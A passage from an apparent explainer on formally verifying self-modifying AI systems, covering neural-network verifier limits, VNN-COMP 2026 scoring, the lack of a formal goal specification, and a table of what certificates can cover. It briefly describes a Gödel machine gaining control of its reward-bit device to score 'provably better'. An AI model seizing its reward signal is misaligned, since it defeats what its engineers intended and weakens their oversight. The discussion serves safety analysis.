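```

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 1, and y must never exceed 1.5. A simple verifier calculates that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the limit. In fact y is always 1, but the verifier does not track the relation between a and b, just as the Linux verifier did not track the relation between two sizes in the Keel example. Splitting the range of x in half fixes this. If x is at most 0.5, a is at most 0.5 and b is at most 1, so y is at most 1.5. The other half works the same way, which completes the proof.

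Splitting works well with one input, but with 3,000 inputs, cutting every range in half would produce 2^3,000 cases. Although modern tools track some relations between values and choose their splits carefully, the growth in cases remains the main difficulty.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems that 13 such tools attempted in July 2026. These are some of the networks:

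| Network | Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifying images with a small transformer | up to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| MalBeWare | Recognizing malware | up to 1.5 million | about 4,000 |
| cGAN | Generating images of a road | up to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | about 150,000 |

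The table lists what the tools tried to prove, whether or not they succeeded. The largest networks with many inputs are all image classifiers, and the transformers with thousands of inputs are tiny. Leading language models are transformers with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and their input can be any text.

The tools' answers are also weaker than certificates. When a tool reports that a property holds, the organizers count the answer as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so the organizers expect some wrong answers. Many of the tools' methods also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. The second-place tool, vibecheck, is AI-written, the product of two months' work with Claude Code.

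The competition's new format, introduced in 2026, allows properties that involve several networks at once. A gate for self-modifications could therefore check whether a new network ever differs from the old one by more than a set amount.

### The missing specification

The sorting routine at the start was an easy case because the old routine served as the specification. An old network can also serve as the specification for new weights if the goal is a smaller or faster network that behaves the same way. But most training is meant to change what the network does, so a proof that the new network gives the old answers on every input would show that the training had failed.

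For an update like that, the engineers would want to know whether the system still pursues the goals they intended, but there is no agreed formal statement of this property. Such a statement would have to define what it means for a set of weights to pursue a goal and specify which goals are intended. It would also need a model of the world, because whether an action serves a goal depends on what happens afterwards.

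The Gödel machine avoids the problem by assuming that someone has already written the goal as a formula. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever an input sets two particular bits of memory to 1. Every proof of improvement is then about those bits. If the machine could gain control of the device that sends them, a rewrite that did so might be provably better by this measure, whatever the engineers meant the bits to represent. Schmidhuber notes that if the highest reward comes from repeating one action forever, the machine may delete most of its own software.

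The host language causes almost none of the difficulty by comparison. The test that accepted the new image classifier adds up 955 terms and compares the result with 0.025. System T can do both. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gate compares counts of passed tests, which an outside program runs under a time limit. The neural-network tools also stop when their time runs out, so a total language could express them with fuel. According to Keles, the library proofs are already in Rocq, whose programs all halt. Rewriting the gates in a total language would take work and might slow some of them down, but it would not improve how they define improvement.

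How much a certificate can cover therefore depends mainly on which part of the system changes:

| What changes | What a certificate could state | What still needs tests or human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A tool or library | It never crashes, or returns the same results as before | Whether the agent works better with it |
| The code that runs the agent | It stays within its budget and asks before certain actions | Whether it solves more tasks |
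| A prompt | Little beyond its length and format | Its effect on the model |
| The weights of a small network | Its outputs stay within limits for a given range of inputs | Its behavior outside that range |
| The weights of a large language model | Almost nothing about its behavior | Almost everything, including its goals |

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by proving properties of the code that surrounds a model. For example, the limit in the earlier `pay` function holds however the weights or prompts change, as long as the agent can't change that function. Statistical Gödel Machines and the Lean agent also depend on code that the system can't change, in their case the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions of their system include a part that the agent can't modify and that can halt the rest. Such a part could be small enough to verify completely, but it could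 halt the system only for faults it can detect.
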